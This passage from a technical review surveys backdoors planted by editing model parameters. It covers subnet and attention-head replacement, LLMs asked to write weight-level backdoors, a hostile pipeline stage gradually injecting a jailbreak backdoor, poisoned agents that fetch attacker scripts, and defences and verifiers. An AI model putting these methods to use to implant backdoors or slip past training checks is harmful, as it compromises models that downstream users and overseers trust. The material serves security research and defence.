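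Subnet replacement also got past Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning in Qi and colleagues' tests. STRIP, a defence that blends other images into each input and checks whether the model's answer stays the same, caught 89% of the images with a patch but also rejected 10% of clean ones.

Hong and colleagues conclude that there can be no complete defence against handcrafted backdoors. They compare the problem to finding an unknown backdoor in a compiled program, where no automatic tool can be expected to find every backdoor, and note that an attacker may change any of millions of parameters by any amount. This is a reasonable argument against a universal detector. It is weaker against a particular detector that the attacker doesn't know about, and it doesn't apply to a defender who can compare the model with a trusted copy.

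### Replacing an attention head

Transformers are harder to cut into independent parts. Each layer contains several attention heads, which combine information from different positions in a text or image, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Layer normalisation rescales all the values at a position together. If an attacker tries to isolate a subnet by setting weights to zero, the subnet's values and the other values still influence each other through this rescaling.

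Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning and Malicious Injection*, came closest to subnet replacement on a transformer. They replaced one attention head in every layer, and the matching slice of the other parameters, with a one-head transformer trained to recognise the trigger. To keep this transformer separate from the rest of the model, they split each layer normalisation into three independent parts. The split changes the computation itself, though the paper describes the architecture as unchanged. An attacker who can only overwrite parameters couldn't make this change.

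The team tested image and text classifiers and reported an attack success rate of at least 99.55% in every case. The loss of accuracy again depended mainly on width. On CIFAR-10, an image transformer with 12 heads per layer lost about 5 points, and a larger one with 16 heads lost 0.3. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, a version of the text model BERT with 12 heads lost 1.5 points, while a smaller one with 8 heads lost 10.7. On traffic signs, accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points, possibly because those models had more heads than they needed.

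Zhao and colleagues found that most of the loss came from removing the old head and little from adding the new one. A head is also a much larger part of a layer than a single channel. Isolating one twelfth of the units on each side of a weight matrix affects 1 − (11/12)², or about 16%, of the weights, compared with 1.99% in the earlier example.

Zhao and colleagues tried removing each head and replaced the one whose removal lowered accuracy the least, which requires access to the model's parameters. In the 12-head image transformer, accuracy fell by 5 points with that head removed, compared with 24 points for the worst choice. The new head doesn't depend on the victim's weights. One trained on traffic signs achieved 100% attack success in a CIFAR-10 model without changes. A grey-box version therefore seems possible, but it would be a gamble for the attacker, as it was with ResNet-101.

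### Language models as weight editors

Handcrafting a backdoor used to take an expert. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, asked five general-purpose language models to do it. Each received the weights of a target model and a written description of the backdoor, but could not run the target, compute gradients or see any task data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets, with 100% attack success on each.

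| Target and task | Weights changed by GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, handwritten digits | 6 (under 0.01%) | 94.99% | 94.99% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83,407 (0.75%) | 91.96% | 90.53% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, news topics | 119,300 (0.02%) | 94.79% | 94.50% |

The other four editors all succeeded on the digits network, and three succeeded on ResNet-18, but none succeeded on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. Changing fewer weights didn't necessarily do less harm. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the smallest successful edit to ResNet-18, changing 29,769 weights, but the network's accuracy fell to 69.47%, and it assigned 24% of ordinary images from other classes to the attacker's class. Tencent's Hy4 changed over 11 million weights in the Qwen model without producing a working backdoor.

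Wang and colleagues evaluated the models that the editors returned and have no complete record of the attempts, so we can't tell from their results how often such a request would succeed. They also used one trigger per target. In the news task, the trigger was a single word at the end of the article, so it was always in the same position relative to the answer, which may have made the job easier.

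*Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) reports similar results for edits to language models. The average attack success rate was 99.2% on the kind of text the editor had worked with and 97.6% on a kind it had not seen. Scores for general capabilities stayed within 1.7 points of the original models' scores. In 17 of 18 runs, the editor chose to change the final layer, sometimes across a whole weight matrix and sometimes in a single neuron. A run cost $1.74 on average, far less than training a replacement model.

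### Backdoors in generated text

The Qwen model in Wang and colleagues' test chose among four labels, so the backdoor had to affect only one decision. A language model writing a reply chooses hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) one after another, and a backdoor can lose its effect partway through the reply. Early weight attacks on transformers mostly avoided this problem. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), they targeted models that classify text, needed a lot of poisoned data and often had side effects on other tasks.

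The survey describes BadEdit (2024) as the first attack to treat a backdoor as a piece of knowledge to insert. BadEdit relies on the idea that feed-forward layers store knowledge somewhat like a lookup table, in which a pattern in the input retrieves a stored response. An attacker who has the weights can edit a few layers so that the trigger retrieves the output the attacker wants. This is harder than changing a single fact because the trigger has to work in many different contexts.

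Later work found that such edits often fail when the model has to write a full answer. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) attributes this to the attacks targeting only the first words of the answer. The triggered model may begin with "Yes" and then refuse the harmful request. The paper proposes changing the model's internal representations instead of just its opening words.

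Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BADENGRAM*, tested text generation in a much larger model, the 176-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. This model looks up short sequences of tokens in a large table of learned values, and a small group of parameters controls how these values enter the rest of the computation. The team changed only that group, which contains 32.8 million parameters, or 0.019% of the model. The change is as narrow as handcrafting parameters or inserting a ready-made subnet, but the team found the new values by training.

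The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. With the trigger, it complied with 47.8% of 115 requests from one benchmark and 64.0% of 50 from another. Without the trigger, the rates were 0.9% and 0%. A different trigger raised compliance on the first benchmark to 67.0%. Accuracy on 100 harmless factual questions fell from 87% to 84%, which could be due to chance.

These success rates are well below the 99% or more that is usual for image classifiers. Liu and colleagues' much higher figure comes from a different method and different tests, so it is too early to say what is typical for language models. The older finding that a very small part of a network can carry a backdoor seems to hold for language models too. There is less evidence that attacks can work with only the architecture, because the attacker had access to the victim's weights in all of these transformer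 experiments.

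## Replacing layers while several machines train one model

In federated learning, every participant holds a whole model and can try to replace all of it. Large language models often don't fit on one participant's machine, so groups that train them over the internet give each machine only some of the layers. Each participant in such a group can change only its own layers, but it has full control over them at every step.

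### How a pipeline trains a model

In pipeline parallelism, developers cut a model into consecutive groups of layers, called stages, and give each stage to a different machine. In the forward pass, each machine computes the outputs of its layers, called activations, and sends them to the next machine. The last machine computes the loss. In the backward pass, each machine sends the previous machine the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations that machine sent it. Each machine uses the gradient it receives to update its parameters.

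A simple model has one weight on each of two machines and outputs w₂ × w₁ × x. Both weights start at 1, x is 2 and the target output is 3. Machine 1 sends 1 × 2 = 2 to machine 2, which computes the output 2 and the loss (2 − 3)² = 1. Machine 2 sends back the gradient 2 × (2 − 3) × 1 = −2. Machine 1 multiplies this by x to get the gradient for its own weight, −4, and with a learning rate of 0.05 it raises w₁ to 1.2. Machine 2 never receives w₁, so if the owner of machine 1 sets w₁ to 5 and the machine sends 10, machine 2 has no direct way to detect that 10 is wrong.

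Companies use pipelines inside their own data centres, where one organisation controls every machine, but in decentralised training the machines belong to volunteers or paid strangers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes decentralised pipeline training as well established and mentions a public run.

Most defences from federated learning don't carry over. Taking a median or using a rule like Krum requires several versions of the same update to compare, but Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that many organisers can afford only one pipeline, so only one machine computes each stage. Activations also vary more with the training data than gradients do, which makes a bad value harder to recognise.

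### Sabotage that shows in the loss

Lu and colleagues split language models across six machines and tested what one hostile stage can do to a model. They assumed that the first and last stages, which handle the training data, were honest. In the forward pass, the attacker reversed the sign of every activation it passed on. In the backward pass, it sent random noise instead of the gradient.

Lu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. When the attacker tampered with 70% of the transmissions, the perplexity of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on Wikipedia text rose from 40 to 2,504 with reversed signs and to 788 with noise. At a rate of 30%, the attacked model ended with a lower perplexity than the untouched one in seven of twelve tests. They suspect that the untouched models had trained for too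 long and overfitted, which would make them a poor baseline for mild attacks.

The successful attacks were pure sabotage, which anyone watching the loss would notice. The operator can then stop the run and go back to an earlier checkpoint. A backdoor is more dangerous because the loss can stay normal.

### A backdoor from one stage

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, report what they believe is the first backdoor attack on a pipeline. They split Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small language model with 16 layers, into four stages of four layers. The attacker held the second stage and so saw neither the training text nor the model's answers. The other participants were fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance, while the attacker wanted the finished model to answer harmful requests whenever the prompt ended with "SUDO".

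The attacker prepares the change before the joint training starts. It downloads the same base model and trains a private copy for 500 steps on a public collection of harmful requests, each with a good and a bad reply. The copy learns to give the bad reply if the trigger is present and the good one otherwise. The attacker freezes every layer outside the second stage, so the whole backdoor has to fit into the four layers it will later control. It then subtracts the base model's weights from the copy's:

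Δ = S<sub>backdoored</sub> − S<sub>base</sub>

Here S stands for the parameters of the second stage. During the joint training, the attacker adds a tenth of Δ to its stage every 25 steps. The tenth and last addition comes at step 250, and the remaining 500 of the 750 steps are ordinary fine-tuning.

Adding a difference, rather than overwriting the weights, preserves what the stage has learned during training. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.60 in the backdoored copy, so its entry in Δ is 0.10 and each addition raises it by 0.01. If the finance training raises the weight by 0.03 over the course of ten additions, it ends at 0.63. Overwriting it with the copy's value would give 0.60 and lose the 0.03.

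The attack barely changed the validation loss, the loss on examples held back from training. With the trigger, the model gave answers to 94% of harmful requests that were classified as unsafe by Llama Guard 3, a model that labels answers safe or unsafe. Fine-tuning without the attack also weakened the model's safeguards, and about 20% of its answers were unsafe, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 74 percentage points.

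The team then gave the finished model 500 steps of safety training on good replies to harmful requests. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. The same training erased the backdoor in a comparison run where the attacker had added all of Δ at the start of fine-tuning.

This difference is hard to explain, because both runs added the same vector in total. Timing may be the reason. In the comparison run, all 750 steps of finance training came after the addition and could weaken it, but only 500 came after the last of the ten small additions. Adding the vector gradually may also have let the rest of the model adjust to it. A run that added the whole vector at step 250 would help separate these explanations.

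The experiment on one small model is enough to prove that an attacker can insert a backdoor through a single middle stage, but it is much weaker evidence of how often such attacks would succeed. The attacker held a quarter of the layers, and would hold a smaller share of a larger model with more stages. The abstract describes the attack as independent of the training data, but Ersoy and colleagues report results for only one dataset. They also chose the size and timing of the additions that worked best among several they tried, so 94% is closer to the attacker's best case than to a typical one. The safety training used a learning rate ten times lower than the fine-tuning did, and stronger safety training might have removed more of the backdoor.

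The attacker also has to know the base model and which layers it will receive. The base model is rarely secret, since every participant needs part of it. An attacker who doesn't know which layers to expect can prepare a separate vector for each possible stage. If several machines hold copies of the same stage, averaging would probably dilute the attack, but the paper doesn't test this.

### Which layers carry a backdoor

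A participant in a pipeline can't choose its layers, so it matters whether a backdoor can be anywhere in a network or only in certain places. Zhuang and colleagues, whose federated attack changed only a few layers, found those layers with a measurement they call layer substitution. It needs a clean model and a backdoored model with the same architecture:

1. Train a model on clean data, then train a copy of it further on data with the trigger.
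2. Replace one layer of the backdoored copy with the same layer of the clean model, and measure how far the attack success rate falls. Put the layer back and repeat this for every other layer.
3. Sort the layers by the size of the fall. In that order, copy backdoored layers into the clean model until its attack success rate reaches a chosen share of the backdoored copy's rate.

The layers copied in step 3 are the backdoor-critical ones. Removing them from the backdoored model weakens the backdoor, and inserting them into the clean model is enough to create it. Step 3 also finds backdoors that depend on several layers together, which step 2 alone could miss.

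In a five-layer image classifier, only the first fully connected layer was critical. The backdoor worked when that layer came from the backdoored model and the rest were clean, and it failed when only that layer was clean. The layer's size makes this less surprising. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues, 2026) lists the dimensions of what appears to be the same network, and by those figures the layer holds about 98% of all the weights.

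The larger networks are better evidence. Against a server using the FLAME defence, Zhuang and colleagues compared a federated attack that replaced only critical layers with one that replaced the same number of randomly chosen other layers. In VGG-19, the attack success rate was 84% with critical layers and 3% with the others. In ResNet-18, the rates were 90% and 46%. FLAME accepted nearly all of the malicious updates in both attacks, so the difference came from the choice of layers. The 46% rate suggests that the backdoor in ResNet-18 was less concentrated in the critical layers.

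The critical layers also change during training. When the attacker identified them in the first round and reused them in every later round, the attack success rate on ResNet-18 was only 38%.

Foroughi and colleagues argue that a swapped layer often works badly in its new network because it was trained on the outputs of the backdoored layers before it, and the clean layers produce slightly different outputs. This mismatch can lower ordinary accuracy and weaken the backdoor. To reduce it, they freeze the clean layers and train the inserted ones a little longer on data with the trigger. Against Multi-Krum on VGG-19, they report an attack success rate of 88%, compared with 57% for the original method. Zhuang and colleagues reported an average of 76% for their original method in what seems to be the same setting, so the improvement may be smaller. All of these results come from small image classifiers.

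Ersoy and colleagues' attacker avoided this mismatch by training its stage with the other stages frozen. It put its backdoor into layers 5 to 8 of 16, the only ones it could change, although Zhuang and colleagues expect critical layers to be mostly deep in the network, where simple features combine into objects. Layer substitution finds where a particular backdoor ended up, but the next one could be in different layers, so a defender who inspected only the deepest layers could miss it.

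An inspector can't easily use the method to search for an unknown backdoor either. Measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger, and the swaps require a clean model for comparison.

### Replacing suspicious layers as a defence

FedSurrogate, the federated defence from Abacha and colleagues, doesn't need the trigger. It replaces the layers on which clients disagree most, measuring disagreement by the cosine distance between two clients' updates to a layer. This distance is 0 if the updates point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The server averages it over all pairs of clients and selects the five layers with the highest averages, because malicious clients are expected to push the layers that carry the backdoor in a different direction from other clients.

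The server then groups clients by their updates to these five layers and provisionally trusts the largest group. Clients with unusual data can also fall outside this group, so the server checks their behaviour over many rounds and readmits some of them. For each client still under suspicion, the server replaces the five layers and gives the repaired model a weight of 0.3 in the average instead of 1. It keeps the client's other layers because they may contain something useful about its data.

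Abacha and colleagues tested this defence against Zhuang and colleagues' attack, which targets critical layers. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 1.1% of the time, but the server wrongly flagged 16.4% of honest clients, more than in the paper's main tests. Two other attacks that the team designed with full knowledge of the defence succeeded at most 2.5% of the time.

The defence kept attack success on CIFAR-10 below 2% when up to 35% of clients were malicious, but attack success rose to 15% at 40% and to 75% at 45%. The honest majority that the method formally requires is therefore not enough in practice. The tests used 20 clients, so going from 35% to 45% takes only two more attackers.

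A pipeline with several machines per stage could perhaps borrow layers in the same way. If each stage has only one machine, there is no other copy to borrow, so the organiser has to check that machine's work another way.

### Checking a participant's work

Lu and colleagues propose that each machine also hold a copy of the previous machine's layers. It receives the previous machine's input and output, recomputes the output, and raises an alarm if its result differs from the output it received. A dishonest machine could send a false input along with a matching output. To detect this, each machine also sends its output two places down the pipeline, where the receiver can compare it with the input reported by the machine in between.

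They argue from the logic of the scheme that it detects every manipulation, but they didn't measure this separately. It should also catch a machine that secretly adds a vector to its weights, provided that the neighbour updates its copy independently and doesn't accept new weights from the machine it is checking. Nobody seems to have tested the scheme against Ersoy and colleagues' attack. Different graphics processors round slightly differently, so the check needs some tolerance, and an attacker could make small changes within it.

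The main objection is cost. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, estimate that such duplication takes up half of the computing resources. They place trusted verifier machines between the stages instead. A verifier recomputes nothing. It keeps a running average m of the activations that pass through it:

m<sub>new</sub> = 0.9 × m<sub>old</sub> + 0.1 × (average over the stage's machines at this step)

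The verifier keeps a similar running average for the gradients. It counts a violation when a machine's values are too far from the running average by any of four distance measures, and it bans the machine after five violations. It bans a machine immediately for a very large deviation. It derives the thresholds from a warm-up period of 1,000 steps in which every machine must be honest.

The team trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 machines. A quarter of the machines in each stage were malicious. The table gives some of the results.

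| What malicious machines sent | Final loss without checks | Final loss with checks | Malicious machines caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values (no attack) | 3.82 | 3.82 | none present |
| Zeros as activations | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations with added noise | 3.89 | 3.83 | 92% |
| Random values as gradients | 9.60 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Gradients with 10% of signs flipped | 3.99 | 3.98 | 0% |

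The verifiers caught the most destructive attacks and missed some milder ones. When 176 machines trained a model with about 4 billion parameters, the verifiers caught 69% of the attackers, and the final loss was 0.05 higher than without an attack. The method assumes that more than half of the machines in each stage are honest. False alarms rose sharply when over 60% of the attackers acted at the same time.

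Dolatabadi and colleagues prove, for a simplified version, that a machine that stays below the threshold can do only limited damage to the training result. This is reassuring about sabotage, but the proof concerns the loss, which a backdoor doesn't need to raise. The trigger also rarely appears in the training data, so a verifier would seldom see the activations that could reveal it. Making the change a tenth at a time also gives the running average time to adapt. The team lists backdoors among the open threats.

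Random spot checks would take less computation than full duplication. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject them because some sabotage ruins a run within a few steps, before a check is likely. This objection is weaker for a backdoor that takes 250 steps to insert. If a trusted machine recomputed a random 10% of a stage's updates, it would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of catching at least one of ten secret additions. Each machine would have to commit to its weights before and after every step, so that it couldn't supply false ones when checked. An attacker could lower the risk of detection to 10% by adding the whole vector in one step, but when Ersoy and colleagues did this at the start of fine-tuning, later safety training erased the backdoor.

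## Whether early corruption survives later training

Training usually continues after an attacker has changed a model's parameters, and experiments support two opposite expectations about what happens to the change. An early change might steer all later training, because the training program computes every gradient from the current parameters. Clean training might instead overwrite the change, since neural networks tend to lose an old skill when they train on something new, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

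### Corrupted initial values

An attacker can corrupt a model before the first training step. Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, ruined the training of small image classifiers by rearranging their random initial weights without changing their values.

The attack relies on the ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into 0. Two neighbouring layers with ReLUs compute

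y = ReLU(B · ReLU(Ax + a) + b),

where x is the input, A and B are weight matrices, and a and b are constants called biases. Pixel values usually range from 0 to 1, so a unit whose incoming weights are nearly all negative outputs 0 for almost every image. The attacker sorts the weights in A so that half of the units get the negative ones and become silent. In B, the attacker puts the negative weights where they multiply the outputs of the active units, and the positive weights where they multiply zeros. The second layer then outputs almost nothing but zeros.

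Suppose there are two inputs and two units in each layer, and the program has drawn the weights −0.6, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 for both matrices. In the first layer, the attacker gives −0.6 and −0.2 to one unit and 0.3 and 0.7 to the other. If both inputs are 1, the first unit computes −0.8 and outputs 0, while the second outputs 1. In the next layer, the attacker gives 0.7 and −0.6 to one unit and 0.3 and −0.2 to the other. They compute 0.7 × 0 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.6 and 0.3 × 0 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.2, so both output 0.

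Training can't repair the silenced ReLU units. The slope of the ReLU is 0 for negative inputs, so the weights leading into a silent unit have a gradient of 0. The weights leading out of it also have a gradient of 0, because that gradient is proportional to the unit's output, which is 0. Statistics such as the mean and variance of the weights don't reveal the attack, because the set of values is unchanged.

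A network that learns nothing would make its developer suspicious, so Grosse and colleagues shifted the arrangement by a few positions, which left a few units active. They tested 50 random seeds per setting. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, networks that normally exceed 98% accuracy reached at most about 50%. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, they peaked slightly above 50% instead of over 90%, and the loss curve did not look suspicious. A developer would still notice the attack on well-known benchmarks like these, because the normal accuracy is public. On a new task, they might blame the data or the model's design. Grosse and colleagues read 115 forum questions about badly performing networks and found only four where the advice could have exposed the attack.

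A milder version of the attack on fully connected networks silenced fewer units. The networks then either learned nothing or reached normal accuracy after longer training. Clean training therefore repaired the damage where enough of the gradient still got through.

Changing the random seed doesn't help if the tampered program is still in use, because the program sorts whatever values it draws. Starting again with a clean program solves the problem. In a wide layer, each unit adds up many products, so the sum almost certainly has the sign the attacker wants. Very small networks were much less vulnerable to the sorting. Changing the optimiser, the learning rate or the method of drawing initial values did not prevent the attack, and a different arrangement of the values also worked on networks that use sigmoids instead of ReLUs. Grosse and colleagues tested only fully connected networks and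 a small convolutional one. The attack would probably do less harm to a transformer, because its residual connections carry each layer's input past the layer even if the layer outputs only zeros.

A model's initial values can also contain a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for two simple kinds of network in which the first layer keeps its random initial values and training changes only the second layer. The backdoor is in the first layer, so training does not change it.

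### Early damage that lasts

Networks with sound initial weights can also suffer lasting damage early in training. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 images that they had blurred by shrinking them from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them again. They then trained it on sharp images for 160 epochs, or passes through the data, as many as an undamaged network received. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up, and its final error rate was up to three times as high. They call this early phase a critical learning period, after a similar phase in the development of animals' eyesight. In another test, they blurred the images for only 40 epochs and varied when the blur began. The network was most sensitive at around epoch 30, and a late blur had little or no effect.

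They explain this with the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's output depends on its weights. They summarise it for the whole network as

tr(F) = E[‖∇<sub>w</sub> log p<sub>w</sub>(y|x)‖²],

where p<sub>w</sub>(y|x) is the probability the network assigns to class y for image x, and E is the average over images and over classes drawn from these probabilities. In normal training, this quantity rises sharply and then falls, even though accuracy still improves a little. Sensitivity to blur rises and falls with it. Blurred images contain no fine detail for the lower layers to detect, so the network came to depend mostly on its top layer. If the images became sharp early enough, the middle layers took over again. After the critical period, the balance between the layers hardly changed.

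Yan, Wang and Li (2021), in *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning*, found the same effect in a simulation with 64 clients that at first trained on only part of their data. If the clients hadn't switched to all of their data by about round 20, the final accuracy stayed lower no matter how long they trained. This happened at every setting the researchers tried for weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step.

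Measuring accuracy can also miss some of the damage. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes networks that processed the left and right parts of each picture in separate pathways. Blurring the right part early in training permanently reduced the networks' use of it, but accuracy fell much less because the networks could rely on the left part.

### Early errors that later training corrects

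*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found no such lasting effect from early label poisoning. In its federated experiments on CIFAR-10, 10% of the clients were malicious and gave images of one class a wrong label. When these clients attacked only during the first 120 of 200 rounds, later clean training corrected the error, though the effect of an attack could last for another 30 to 50 rounds. Poisoning only the last 60 rounds did more harm to the finished model.

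These findings are compatible with critical learning periods because the experiments measured different things. Achille and colleagues measured overall accuracy after the network had missed something its lower layers needed to learn. Wei and colleagues measured one planted error, which every correctly labelled image of that class contradicted in later rounds. Achille and colleagues also found that lasting harm depended on the kind of corruption. When they shuffled the labels or turned the images upside down early in training, the network recovered quickly after they stopped. Replacing the images with random noise did less lasting harm than blurring them. They suggest that the network learns nothing about real images from noise, but wrongly learns from blurred images that there is no fine detail.

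A backdoor doesn't stop the network from learning, and clean training examples rarely contain the trigger, so they don't directly contradict the backdoor. It can still fade, because later training may change the weights it uses while improving other behavior.

An early attack in federated learning has more time to fade, but it is also harder to detect. *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning* (Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq, 2021) tested a defence that looks for clients whose models fail to improve. The defence made fewer mistakes when the server only monitored clients at first and began excluding them later, because honest and malicious clients are hard to tell apart in the first rounds.

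### Weights that training leaves alone

All of these timing experiments changed the training data. An attacker who writes parameters directly can also choose values that survive later training, because gradient descent does not change a weight whose gradient is 0 on every training example.

Suppose an attacker inserts a unit that computes ReLU(v·x − 5), where v·x is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs. This sum is at most 4 on ordinary data and 12 on data with the trigger, so the unit outputs 0 on ordinary data and 7 when the trigger is present. Because the unit outputs 0 on clean data, its incoming and outgoing weights get no gradient from that data.

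This protection can fail if the unit takes input from earlier layers that are still learning. Those layers may change enough to raise the sum above 5 on some ordinary input, and the unit then starts to get gradients. Qi and colleagues' subnets avoid this problem because they take no input from the rest of the network. However, they trained the subnets to output values close to 0 on ordinary images, not exactly 0, so clean training could still change them slowly.

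Weight decay also shrinks weights that have no gradient, so those changed early in pretraining shrink far more than those changed just before fine-tuning. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, it typically multiplies each weight by 0.99999 at every step. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the weights in v would still have 99% of their original size. After 100,000 steps of pretraining, they would have 37%, and the sum for a triggered input would have fallen from 12 to about 4.4. If the developer exempts biases from decay, as is common, the threshold would still be 5 and the trigger would no longer work.

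### The persistence theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can give every weight in a network a gradient of 0. They call a network with weights w persistent for a loss function ℓ if

∇ℓ(w) = 0,

which means that gradient descent on ℓ doesn't change it at all. Their theorem says that for any network N of size |N| and depth d, there is another network N′ that gives the same output for every input and is persistent for every loss function. N′ has a depth of d + 1 and a size of O(|N|), which means at most a constant multiple of |N|. The attacker can build it in time proportional to |N|.

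To construct N′, the attacker places three copies of N side by side and adds one output unit that takes a majority vote. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and the new unit outputs 1 if

o₁ + o₂ + o₃ ≥ 3/2,

where o₁, o₂ and o₃ are the outputs of the copies. The proof considers a change to any single weight:

- A weight inside one copy can affect only that copy's vote. The other two copies still agree with each other, so the majority stays the same.
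- A weight in the output unit doesn't matter either, within limits. The copies always agree, so the sum is either 0 or 3, and any threshold between these values gives the same result. One copy's vote can also count for more or less than 1 without changing the outcome, as long as its coefficient stays above −1/2.

A small change to one weight therefore never changes the output, so every gradient is 0. If N has a backdoor, N′ has it too, and gradient descent can't remove it even if the developer knows the trigger and trains on triggered inputs with the correct labels.

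A developer who fine-tuned N′ would see that the loss never changed, a clear sign of a problem. A backdoor is less conspicuous if training leaves only the backdoor's own weights unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues describe one that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the attacker can produce. On all other inputs, the part that checks signatures has no effect on the output, so its weights can have a gradient of 0 while the rest of the network trains normally.

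The theorem covers only gradient descent, and other common training steps can break the construction. Weight decay shrinks the three coefficients in the output unit. If the threshold is exempt from decay, the unit stops outputting 1 once the coefficients fall below 1/2, which takes about 69,000 steps at the settings used above. If the threshold shrinks at the same rate, the vote doesn't change.

Noise is a problem for the attacker because the proof covers only changes to one weight at a time. Random noise on all the weights can change the votes of two copies at once, which changes the majority. The ordinary randomness of training, which comes from the choice of examples, doesn't have this effect because the gradient is 0 on every example.

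Developers who adapt a model to a new task often re-initialise its last layer, which means giving that layer's weights new random values. In N′ this would remove the majority vote, and the copies' weights would then get gradients again if the copies consist of ordinary differentiable units. The construction also needs outputs of 0 or 1, whereas language models output probabilities for thousands of tokens. Averaging three copies' probabilities would not make the gradients 0.

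### Backdoors in language models after clean training

Fine-tuning on clean data only slightly weakened Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors. For language models, most of the evidence comes from studies of data poisoning.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. They added poisoned examples until a trigger almost always made the model switch from English to German. They then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples with clean ones. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The original run had about 71,000 steps left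 at the checkpoint where they resumed, so we can't tell whether either backdoor would have lasted to the end.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed backdoors through all the usual stages of training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data containing 0.1% poisoned documents, then turned them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a file path containing "anthropic", and the other was a string of rare characters.

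The later training was clean and had three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program can check. The table shows attack success rates for the largest model with the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document, which states the malicious rule in ordinary prose.

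| After this stage | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| DPO | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at the same prompt produced the malicious command, so the success rate for a single attempt may be much lower. With the file path, the final rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The rate was low right after pretraining, and clean supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models the format of a conversation, raised it.

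Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, got a very different result. During supervised fine-tuning, they inserted a backdoor that made models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests. Clean DPO lowered the backdoor's success rate to almost zero, and so did PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model trained on people's preferences.

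The two teams used safety preferences from the same public dataset, so the planted behaviour may explain much of the difference. The dataset teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the backdoor of Sanderson and colleagues, but it contains little about which command to run for a particular file path. However, the teams also inserted their backdoors at different points and counted successes differently, so this comparison doesn't prove the explanation.

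Sanderson and colleagues argue that the clean training had only deactivated their backdoor. Their best evidence comes from PPO, where poisoning the reward model's training data had almost no effect by itself but, in the larger models, brought back a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning. If the developer ran clean DPO between these two stages, the poisoned reward model did not bring the backdoor back. A success rate near zero therefore doesn't show that a backdoor is gone, though further clean training may make it harder to bring back.

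Distillation is a more drastic form of clean training. A new model, the student, learns to imitate the answers of an existing model, the teacher, without inheriting any of its parameters. In the image-classification experiments of *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), backdoors with artificial triggers worked almost perfectly in the teacher and almost never in a student trained only on clean images. A backdoor did carry over if its trigger was a pattern that already occurred in clean images, because the student then learned the malicious rule from the teacher's answers to those images.

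### A missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment in which someone replaces part of a language model's parameters early in pretraining and follows the model to the end. Ersoy and colleagues changed parameters directly, but only during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues covered the whole of training, but they placed poisoned documents at random positions in the pretraining data, so they didn't test the effect of an early change. The experiment is possible on a smaller model such as Pythia, whose code, intermediate checkpoints and optimiser states are public. It would have to vary the time of the replacement and the strength of weight decay separately, because parameters replaced earlier also undergo more decay.

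## Flipping bits of stored parameters

Overwriting a checkpoint or a subnet requires permission to write to the file or memory that holds the model. An attacker without this permission can sometimes still change parameters by running a program on the same machine, because one program's memory accesses can flip bits in another program's data.

### How Rowhammer works

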